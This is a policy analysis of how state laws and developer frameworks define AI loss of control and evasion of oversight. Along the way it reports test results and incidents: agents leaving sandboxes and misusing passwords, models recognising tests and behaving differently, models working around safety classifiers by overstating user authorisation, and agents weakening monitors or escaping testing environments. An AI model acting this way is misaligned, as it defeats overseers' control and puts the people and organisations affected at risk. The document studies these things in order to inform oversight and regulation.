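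By either measure, the improvement since Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could be chance. In 1,700 scenarios, rates of 3.1% and 3.3% would be about 53 and 56 cases, and repeating the test could easily reverse the order.

Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better, but thinks that training examples and exercises about respecting boundaries may have helped. If the exercises resembled Siren, the models may have improved more on Siren than in situations the training didn't cover.

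In one test of Mythos 5, this propensity also had effects outside the sandbox. The UK's AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

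### Models that recognize tests

The main objection to these results is that models often recognize when someone is testing them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Pogorelec reports that the model also voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic admits makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

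Models' suspicion that they are being tested also affects what they do. Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to look for cases in which a model treats a situation as a test and this shapes a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 showed a clear link of this kind in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. AISI's 96% figure measures something different, because AISI counted cases in which the possibility of a test occurred to the model, whereas Anthropic looked for an effect on its choices.

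A model can also suspect that it is being tested without writing this in the scratchpad where it reasons. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview did this in about 29% of transcripts. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the model was most aware of being tested in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control. Tests of serious misbehavior may be the easiest to recognize, because agents rarely get a chance to sabotage their successors in real work.

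None of this proves that the models behave worse when they think a situation is real. That depends on how much suspicion changes their behavior and on how often they are suspicious in ordinary work. A simple average shows how the two combine:

rate of violations = w × b₁ + (1 − w) × b₂

Here w is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, b₁ is its rate of violations in those cases, and b₂ is its rate in the others. Suppose, for illustration, that a model breaks rules 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it does not. If it is suspicious in 96% of test cases, the test gives a rate of about 1.4%. If it is suspicious in only 10% of real cases, its real rate is 9.1%, nearly seven times the test rate. If it is suspicious equally often in test and real cases, the two rates are the same.

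Developers could try to estimate b₂ from the cases in which the model suspected nothing, but at 96% awareness, a test with 1,000 cases would leave only 40. Even if the model broke no rules in any of them, its true rate of rule-breaking without suspicion could still be as high as about 7%. The 40 cases might also be unusual, perhaps because they offered little temptation.

Believing that it is being tested could also make a model behave worse. A model that mistakes a real network for part of an exercise might attack it more freely than it would if it knew that people depended on it. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often models are aware of being tested but gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect.

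Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, asks it to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. This is a goal for training, and a high score for recognizing tests does not prove that the training failed. Anthropic's researchers also argued, as Transformer reports, that behaving better when watched need not be malicious, since people do the same. This is a fair point about character, but it does not help a developer find out what the model will do when nobody is watching.

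Monitoring real work gives better evidence. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorized. These and similar problems occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. In these cases the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own, and Anthropic found no long-term deception or evasion of oversight.

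The same model misused outside resources in 12.7% of Siren scenarios, over a thousand times the rate of just under 0.01% found by monitoring. The two figures are compatible because every Siren scenario includes a temptation, while most real work includes none. The lower rate is also counted per completion, which is only one response in what may be a long task, and monitoring misses anything the monitors can't recognize. Even at that rate, ten million completions would include almost 1,000 incidents.

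Anthropic advises caution about how often bad behavior appears in its audits, because its researchers deliberately search for interesting failures and adapt scenarios to particular models. They then ask whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would act the same way there. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats audits before release as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring in use and investigating incidents. That seems the right weight to give audits on present evidence. Bad behavior in a realistic test is a good reason for stronger safeguards, but if a model behaves well when it suspects it is being tested, that is weak evidence that those safeguards are unnecessary.

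### How close propensity comes to "evading"

Of developers' measures, propensity, or what a model tends to do, comes closest to the word "evading" in the state laws, because evading is something a model does. Google DeepMind's stealth level uses similar language about undermining human control, but describes what a model can do. A high MASK score shows a tendency to lie, but most lies to a user don't weaken the developer's control.

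The Siren results fit the word better, since a sandbox is one of the main ways a developer controls an agent. Under the functional reading of the clause, getting outside the sandbox is enough. The purposive reading also depends on what the model was trying to do, and the test gives some evidence of that. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when researchers described the sandbox and its limits in the model's instructions and told it to stop and report if it lacked permission.

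If a model stops leaving the sandbox once it knows the rule, it was probably mistaken about its permissions. Crossing the boundary despite knowing the rule is much stronger evidence of evasion. The newest models did this in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. With two further safeguards, a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and an automatic check on commands before they ran, misuse fell to zero in five of the six models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

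Even a perfect measure of evasion would provide little information about the harm that the laws require. A Siren scenario can record that a model took a password, but the outer sandbox prevents any real loss. Suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a year and one in 10,000 offers a similar opportunity. At a rate of 3.1%, the agents would use something forbidden 31 times a year, and at 39%, 390 times. Whether any of these acts could kill more than 50 people depends on what the passwords give access to and whether anyone intervenes, which the test doesn't measure.

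Small violations may not predict large ones. A model that uses a password without permission to finish a software update might still refuse to tamper with hospital equipment. Another might respect every file permission but resist shutdown in a rare situation that testers didn't anticipate. Researchers can't safely wait for serious violations in real use to find out, so they rely on simulated ones, which models may recognize as simulations.

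Anthropic's risk reports are the main attempt to assess whether a model's propensities could lead to catastrophe, and they rely on judgment. A rating of "low" doesn't include an expected number of deaths or a probability that a court could compare with the statute. If a developer relied on such a rating to call the risk immaterial, its opponents could answer that even a small chance of such a large harm may be material.

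## How developers' frameworks answer the legal duty on loss of control

California's act defines a catastrophe, but each large developer decides which abilities could lead to one and how it will respond to them. The developer publishes these decisions, and the act requires it to follow them.

### What a framework has to contain

According to the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. Several of these relate to loss of control. The developer has to explain how it sets and assesses its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies based on the results, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company.

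The act sets no minimum for any of this. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the law does not specify which standards or methods a company must adopt, but requires the company to follow whatever it has laid out.

Suppose a developer decides that a model could evade control if it can switch off a monitor unnoticed. The developer sets a threshold of one success in ten tests and promises that an engineer will approve every change a model above the threshold makes to internal systems. If the developer then skips the approvals, it violates the act even if nothing goes wrong. It would probably have broken no rule by letting the same model do the same work if it had never written the threshold.

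A developer probably can't leave evasion out of its framework altogether, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes it. But the act only requires the developer to describe its approach, and a paragraph explaining that senior staff will weigh the evidence case by case counts as a description.

Developers can also change their frameworks. They must review them at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic, which endorsed the act, argued that this stops companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". But nobody has to approve the justification, so a developer can still drop a commitment as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

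### Models that only employees use

The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". This wording fits the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026 better than "evading control" does, because a monitor is an oversight mechanism and the agents got around it without leaving the company's systems. But the duty concerns only catastrophic risk, so a developer could conclude that an agent doing routine coding was never likely to hurt more than 50 people.

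Outsiders will rarely see that reasoning. Developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, but they may replace the quarterly schedule with another "reasonable schedule" that they choose and report to the office. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the September amendments removed the underlying assessments from the public disclosure rules. The office must limit access to the summaries to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act. From January 2027 the office will publish yearly figures on critical safety incidents, but it does not have to publish a similar report on the summaries.

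Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. For example, a list of the monitors that a model can evade would help a thief. But a watchdog group can check whether a company follows its framework only if the company publishes something about its conduct, and it may publish nothing about a model it uses only internally.

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI called on California to require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. This rule would be stricter than the existing act, which required OpenAI to describe how it manages internal risks but did not specifically require it to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had lobbied against the act a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a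 company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that if such rules came to apply more widely, their cost could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the rules might also be necessary.

### Five companies' answers

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025), before any other major developer had explained how it would comply with California's AI safety law. The framework treats "AI sabotage and loss of control" as a risk category, with tiers for assessing models. Anthropic's threshold for catastrophic sabotage is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner than that policy because it defines tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them.

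OpenAI also has two documents. OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May and designates it for California's act, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The Frontier Governance Framework's definition of loss of control includes evading the controls of a developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition therefore combines the evasion clause with part of the crime clause.

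The top two of OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control are closer to the evasion clause than any of the Preparedness Framework's binding levels. A model reaches the middle tier if it works about as well as a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors its written reasoning. At the top tier, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out "evasion of human control". But OpenAI calls most of this exploratory and does not assign a specific safeguard to each tier. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

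The document is also narrower than the act in places. It covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight, whereas the act gives those risks as one example of what internal use can cause. Its summary of severe harm refers to more than 50 "fatalities", but the act also counts serious injuries. The word "including" before that summary may mean that injuries are covered too.

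Google DeepMind has a threshold for a closely related ability, stealth combined with situational awareness. This is the most definite of the five answers, because reaching the threshold has consequences for release and for high-risk internal uses. The framework addresses "specific scenarios" in which misalignment could cause significant or severe harm, so it doesn't claim to cover every way a model could escape control.

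Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists loss of control, which Meta's December 2025 policy did not cover, as one of three areas of catastrophic risk. Meta introduced the new section along with safety reports on its models, starting with Muse Spark.

xAI set a limit on how often a model may lie, which is related to evasion but much narrower. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of a comparison of developers by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that xAI's safeguards against loss of control did not correspond to this threshold. A company in that position can measure a danger without having decided what the measurement is for.

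| Developer | How its framework covers evasion of control |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own category with tiers in the legal document, and a threshold for sabotage in the voluntary one |
| OpenAI | Its own category with three tiers, mostly exploratory, and an overall judgment of the risk |
| Google DeepMind | A related threshold, for stealth and situational awareness |
| Meta | Its own risk area since version 2 |
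| xAI | A related limit, on lying (August 2025 version) |

All five companies therefore address loss of control, which most of them did not do in 2024, but their commitments may be limited. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that their frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

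### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, five weeks after the act took effect. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was not certain the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the High rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model deceiving its developer, hiding its abilities or sabotaging research. In the group's account, Gallagher says that OpenAI announces the safeguards associated with the rating at the start of its safety report, but later acknowledges that they may not appear to meet the framework's standard. Because California's act requires companies to follow their own frameworks, Midas argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

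OpenAI had already answered in that safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous and could seem to require the safeguards for any internal deployment of a model rated High for cybersecurity. It had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked.

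OpenAI thus conceded that its text could be read as Midas read it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, favored Midas's reading and said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Midas also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That seems right, because readers of the framework had no way to know about the condition until OpenAI explained it in a document about a model that the condition exempted.

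OpenAI's reading also depends on a fact about long-range autonomy that the company could not establish. It admitted that it had no "robust evaluations" for this ability, so it relied on expert judgment and on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Midas replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

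The evidence in OpenAI's own report is mixed:

- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.
- The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on networks, compared with eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought this suggested better long-horizon autonomy.
- Irregular, a security company, gave the model a separate set of multi-stage attacks to plan and carry out, and it solved none of them.

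A careful reviewer could have decided either way. OpenAI treated its uncertainty about hacking ability as a reason to assume the High level, but it did not treat its uncertainty about autonomy the same way. If it had, it would have been required to have the safeguards under its own reading.

OpenAI could not easily have supplied them. It had monitored its internal coding agents for five months, but only by checking their activity after the fact, which it acknowledged would not be adequate for a report on internal deployment risks. Apollo Research, which tested the model, found that it rarely deceived people but had become much better at sabotage. On tasks that instructed it to sabotage another model, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave. That is a reasonable argument that the risk was low, but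 it does not address what the framework required.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. California's attorney general, who enforces the act, took no public position. The office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The lawsuit the attorney general announced in November concerns agents that escaped from testing environments.

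The Hugging Face breach revived the complaint because the models involved reportedly worked by themselves for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that they "clearly" had long-range autonomy, so the safeguards were required even under OpenAI's reading (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). Several experts went further and said the models seemed to have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this and said it was conducting a review.

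Johnston conceded that the wording of the Critical level was also open to dispute. One way to reach it requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were serious enough.

A similar complaint today would have to start from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework rather than its Preparedness Framework. The newer document repeats the phrase about severity levels, but contains neither the pledge to halt development nor the rule that Midas accused the company of breaking. Departing from the Preparedness Framework would probably no longer, by itself, breach the framework that the act requires. The attorney general could still act against a materially misleading statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk, including one about the Preparedness Framework.

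### Precise promises and vague ones

When a law defines loss of control by its outcome, a developer's duty is only as strict as the developer's own framework. If two companies' models each disable a monitor in three tests out of 1,000, the danger to the public is the same, but the legal consequences can differ. A company that has promised to stop using any model that does so more than once in 1,000 tests breaks the act if it carries on. A company that has made the less useful promise to consider all the relevant evidence can carry on lawfully.

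The fines are too small to affect this much either way. The maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to be covered by the framework rules, and far less for the leading developers. The embarrassment of an enforcement case probably matters more to developers than the fine, and a vague framework helps them avoid both.

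Gallagher sees Anthropic's two documents as an attempt to minimize what the law can enforce. A more charitable explanation is that companies would promise less if every promise became enforceable, and a voluntary policy lets them try out ambitious commitments that they may need to revise. OpenAI's legal document is also broader than the Preparedness Framework in some respects, since it covers harmful manipulation and has tiers for loss of control.

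The policy analyst Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, has defended the act's lack of prescriptive standards more generally. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. The history of autonomy thresholds supports this view. A developer can rewrite its thresholds in weeks. If a legislature had copied the 2023 frameworks into law, it would have required tests for replication on rented servers, and it might still be debating how to add hidden copies inside a developer's own data center.

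This is a strong argument for letting developers choose their tests, but a weaker one for letting them leave open what they will do about the results. A law could let a company measure evasion however it liked and still require it to name a result that would make it stop using the model. Ziosi and colleagues, who favor the act's approach, say the level of detail in frameworks is one of the choices California makes as it implements the act. They also want the state to verify what companies report.

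Some of the act's supporters now want more than disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued soon after the act passed that "mere transparency is insufficient". In December 2025, Anthropic called for "flexible, lightweight requirements". Its later *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which lists loss of control among the main risks, accepts that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments need to play a larger part.

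### What Illinois's auditors will and won't check

An earlier version of California's bill required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. Illinois will require annual audits from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must assess whether the developer has complied with the Illinois act, including the duty to follow its own framework, and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Its report must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state.

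An audit of this kind would have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. An independent expert with access to the company's records would have had to decide whether the missing safeguards were a deviation, and the public would have seen at least part of the answer. The audit might have come too late, though, because an annual review can take place months after a release.

The auditor does not have to decide whether the developer's thresholds are adequate. If a framework promises that staff will make a holistic judgment about loss of control, the auditor can check that they met and kept a record of the meeting. The duties that Levi and colleagues list do not include testing whether a model can evade its monitors, or whether a threshold is low enough to give warning before people get hurt. The auditor might recommend a stricter threshold, but nothing in Levi and colleagues' summary obliges the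 developer to adopt it.

Financial auditors have the advantage of checking a company's statements about itself against accounting rules that the company did not write. In the United States, a private board of experts writes those rules under the supervision of a federal regulator. Gallagher suggests a similar arrangement for AI, and warns that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its own compliance framework would probably find that the company had followed it, because the framework is so easy to follow.

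## Whether an outcome definition suits loss of control better

If auditors check developers only against thresholds that the developers chose, much depends on the legal definition behind those thresholds. The state laws define catastrophic risk mainly by its outcome. The case for applying such a definition to loss of control has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The purpose of the laws is to prevent mass casualties and enormous damage, whoever or whatever causes them.
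2. A threshold that describes a misuse actor works only if there is one.
3. A loss of control can happen without a misuse actor.
4. A definition by outcome works whether or not there is one.
5. A definition by outcome therefore suits loss of control better.

The argument shows that an outcome definition suits loss of control better, but only because it compares that definition with one alternative, a definition based on a human misuser. Developers also have to know what to measure, and governments have to know when to stop a model. An outcome definition helps much less with either task.

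### Whether casualties and damage are the right harm

The claim about the purpose of the laws may be too narrow. Suppose AI systems come to run a country's electricity, payments and government offices, and nobody can replace or overrule them any more. If these services kept working, this would not be a catastrophe under the state laws. Yet the people of that country would have lost control of the systems, perhaps permanently, and would have no remedy if the systems later treated them badly.

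Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that regulators can weigh harms against benefits for ordinary industrial dangers, such as chemicals or workplace accidents, but that some mistakes with frontier AI "cannot be undone, including permanent loss of control over the future".

Defenders of the outcome definition could argue that a developer who foresees a permanent loss of control also foresees deaths or property damage, because losing control would eventually cause them. This is plausible if the AI systems are hostile, but less so if they govern tolerably well for decades, and by then nobody could trace the harm to a single incident. The definition's property threshold may give defenders a better argument. A large AI data center costs billions of dollars, so if an escaped model permanently locked the owner out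 of one, the loss of property could exceed $1 billion even if nobody was hurt.

A legislature could also add to the list of catastrophic outcomes any loss of control over a frontier model that people cannot reverse within, say, 30 days. This would still be a definition by outcome, because it names a result, the loss of control, and leaves the cause open. The objection is therefore a better reason to lengthen the list than to stop defining risks by outcome.

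The state laws also depend more on causes than the argument implies, because harm counts only if it results from one of three kinds of conduct. They probably don't cover the hospital agent that kills 120 patients by deleting a backup system, but a definition based only on outcomes would. Such a definition would also cover a bridge that collapses because an engineer trusted a model's arithmetic. Legislators may not have wanted to include cases like the bridge, and the list of conduct excludes them.

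### Thresholds with no attacker in them

Actor-based thresholds fail when there is no actor, but a developer can remove the actor and keep the rest of the threshold. For example, Google DeepMind's stealth level describes only what a model can do, and Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies whether or not anyone directs the model toward sabotage. So the failure of actor-based thresholds is not by itself a reason for defining thresholds by outcomes rather than capabilities.

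The best argument for an outcome definition is that capability thresholds matter only because of the outcomes the capabilities could lead to. Nobody would restrict a model for being able to copy a large file unless copying it could lead to something worse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm. But this argument only makes the outcome a reason for having a threshold, not a replacement for it.

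Someone could also argue that a person is always responsible for a loss of control. A customer may have given the agent too many permissions, or an engineer may have ignored an alert. Accident investigators in other industries rightly look for such decisions, because people can decide differently next time.

However, a careless engineer is not a misuse actor. Testers have no uplift to measure when someone wanted no harm and didn't ask the model for help causing it. The argument depends only on the claim that a loss of control *can* happen without a misuser, and the breaches of 2026 support that claim well enough.

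### Predicting a harm that has never happened

A court could apply an outcome definition after a disaster by counting the dead, even if there was no attacker. But a developer has to apply it beforehand, with no past cases to count.

By a statistical rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in T years could still have a rate as high as about 3/T a year, at the 95% confidence level, if the rate is constant. Three years of capable agents without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a rate of one catastrophe a year. Developers would need 300 years without a catastrophe to show by counting alone that the rate is below one a century. The rate is not constant, however, because the models keep changing.

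Waiting for the first case would give better evidence, but the harm would be unacceptable. The evidence may also come too late to correct the harm, either because people have died or because nobody can regain control of the model. Penalties imposed afterwards would not deter companies much, since a company can lose no more than it owns.

The state laws partly avoid this problem by defining a *risk* of the outcome, so a developer's duties begin before any harm. But a developer can judge that risk only from what it can observe now, such as the model's abilities, its behavior in tests and the gaps in its monitoring. Under an outcome definition, the developer does not have to describe an attacker but must forecast the outcome, which may be harder.

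Insurers make forecasts of this kind for terrorism. Many stopped covering it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2002 Congress created a program under which the government shares the largest losses. The federal government also requires insurers to price hypothetical attacks. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the federal government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

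In an exercise on loss of control, the Treasury might describe an agent that gets administrator access to a cloud provider and starts deleting customers' data and backups. Each insurer would work out which of its customers use that provider and what an hour of deletion would cost them. If the insurers' estimates added up to 4,000 customers losing an average of $10,000 an hour, the total damage would be $40 million an hour and would reach $1 billion after 25 hours.

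That would be useful to know, because the question would then be about detection rather than catastrophe. A provider that can reliably notice and stop the agent within a day stays below the legal threshold. Insurers also know things that no AI developer does, such as which hospitals and banks depend on the same provider. However, insurance often pays for lost business, which may not count as property damage under the state laws.

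The exercise would be much less useful for estimating how likely the event is. Insurers can estimate the cost of an escape without knowing whether a model will attempt it, just as they can estimate the cost of a bomb at a given address without knowing whether anyone will plant one. In the risk formula for a model that escapes by itself, they could help estimate the chance that an unstopped act crosses the legal threshold, but not the model's propensity to act.

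Requiring companies to buy insurance would also force someone to put a price on the probability. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed mandatory liability insurance for AI developers, arguing that insurers would then stake their own capital on their risk assessments. An insurer that charged $5 million a year for $1 billion of cover would be betting that the chance of a total loss that year was below one in 200. Its estimate could be badly wrong, but it would have a reason to press developers about their monitoring.

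Insurance can cover only limited losses, however. Even the federal terrorism insurance program caps the annual losses it covers at $100 billion. A private market might price coverage for an escape that costs $2 billion, but it could hardly do so for one that costs $500 billion, because no insurer could pay the claim, and no one could write a policy against a permanent loss of control.

### Harm with no single incident

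Definitions that require a single incident don't easily cover gradual harm. The obvious fix is to count all the harm from one model over a fixed period, such as a year. California's July 2025 draft moved partway toward this with the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct".

Counting harm over a longer period would also cover ordinary product defects. If a chatbot gives ten million people bad tax advice that costs them $100 each, the total is $1 billion. That is serious, but the developer can correct it quickly, and few people would call it a catastrophe. An agent that steals slowly from thousands of companies is different if no one can stop it. To cover gradual harm from a loss of control without covering ordinary defects, a legislature could keep the monetary threshold and drop the single-incident requirement only for harm that continues after the developer has tried to end it.

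### How high to set the line

The state laws' threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if those phrases mean only 2,000 people and $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times higher for people and 200 times higher for money.

Some of the worst software disasters on record fall between the two thresholds. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Russian military intelligence aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million computers, and the insurer Parametrix put the losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. A loss of control that did as much damage as NotPetya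 would be well above the state threshold, if the losses counted as property damage, but at most one-twentieth of OpenAI's.

The gap between the thresholds matters more for loss of control than for weapons. A biological weapon that works at all might kill thousands, so a test of whether a model helps build one would have much the same result under either threshold. The damage from an escaped agent, however, depends on how long it runs. At $40 million an hour, the cloud agent would pass the state threshold on its second day but would need about seven months to reach $200 billion. If an agent did that much damage for seven months, it would be because people could not stop it, so a very high threshold for this kind of harm comes close to requiring that control is already beyond recovery.

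There is a reasonable case for OpenAI and California to set different thresholds. OpenAI uses its threshold to choose the capabilities that may oblige it to halt development, which is expensive, so it can defend a threshold of extreme harm. California uses its threshold to decide which risks a developer must write about, which costs little, so the threshold can be lower. But on this reasoning, the right threshold depends on what happens when it is crossed, so using a threshold that legislators wrote for one purpose can cause problems when applied to another.

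### The outcome line as a reason to stop a model

Anthropic did this in a draft federal bill it circulated in Congress in 2026. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of catastrophic risk, which closely follows California's, including the requirement of a single incident. Under the draft, this definition determined when the government could block a model.

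Under the conditions Stanciuc (2026) sets out in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed the 50-person or $1 billion threshold, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Novara Media adds that officials would have to establish that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

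The Department of Commerce would then have had to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could have suspended the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the judge would have owed no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, so hardly anyone could have blocked a model below the threshold for that reason.

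The imminence requirement suits an attack better than an escape. A bomb plot or a weapons program leaves signs beforehand, such as purchases and messages, and if the attackers depend on the developer's service, blocking the model hinders them even at the last moment. A model that will evade control next week may look like any other model today. Once copies of it are running on someone else's servers, a court order would bind a developer that no longer controls them. An order could therefore be both lawful and useful for only a few hours, or never. It would still work against a model hiding inside its developer's own data center, if someone had found it.

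Critics focused on how hard the power would be to use. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom Hashim quotes, pointed out that the judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and blocking it for three months would cost $4 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so blocking is worthwhile. A judge might well work that out from the evidence of risk, but the only figure the draft would require the judge to consider is the $4 billion.

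Hashim also objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. This weakness is worse for loss of control than for misuse, because the police may learn of a weapons plot on their own, but evidence that a model is evading its monitors exists mostly inside the company. Mowshowitz similarly warns that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company.

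Mowshowitz wanted the government to have the power to take a model down first and argue about it later. He conceded that the draft allowed a temporary restraining order without notice, but called this a fig leaf. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power uses the same severity threshold but comes closer to what he wanted, because it lets the Secretary of Commerce issue the order. Hashim did think Anthropic's draft improved on that bill in some respects, including its treatment of security, containment failures and automated AI research.

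Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He defended the high standard of proof as a protection against abuse of a substantial power, but accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said Anthropic had taken the severity threshold directly from California law, and that the draft left liability and the government's other powers intact. He added that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" and promised to revise the wording on state laws. In December, Amodei admitted mistakes in the process and said he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

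Cimino's concern about abuse is serious, because an official who can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so. His appeal to California law is weaker, because California does not use its threshold to decide when to block a model. Regulators who can stop a product usually do so at a lower threshold. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 aircraft the next day because it could no longer assume that the other panels would hold.

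Anthropic had itself suggested something closer to the aviation approach in its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, which gave legislators several options for blocking unsafe models (Anthropic, 2026). Under one of them, an agency could act if a developer had not completed a required evaluation, if the evaluator had not had enough time or access, or if an assessment found a "significant risk" of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Imminence affected only the speed of the remedy, since it could justify a provisional order that would lapse unless a court upheld it. The October draft made imminence a condition for blocking a model at all.

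With a trigger based on a missing or inadequate evaluation, nobody has to predict the outcome, which is a particular advantage for loss of control. Proving that an evaluator had three days and no access to the internal logs is much easier than proving that a model is about to kill 51 people. The trigger's weakness is that a thorough evaluation can still reach the wrong answer.

### Two cases for the alternatives

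Suppose an agent in a test finds a stray password, leaves its sandbox and spends four hours on its developer's network. It damages nothing, and an engineer notices it and shuts it down. At another company, AI systems write the code that trains the next model, making thousands of changes a day. As far as anyone knows, the systems have never disobeyed an instruction, but the staff now approve changes they do not understand.

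Under an outcome definition, neither case is a catastrophe. The escape may be evidence that a worse escape is foreseeable. The research company has had no incident to examine, although now would be the best time to prevent any harm its models might do in three years.

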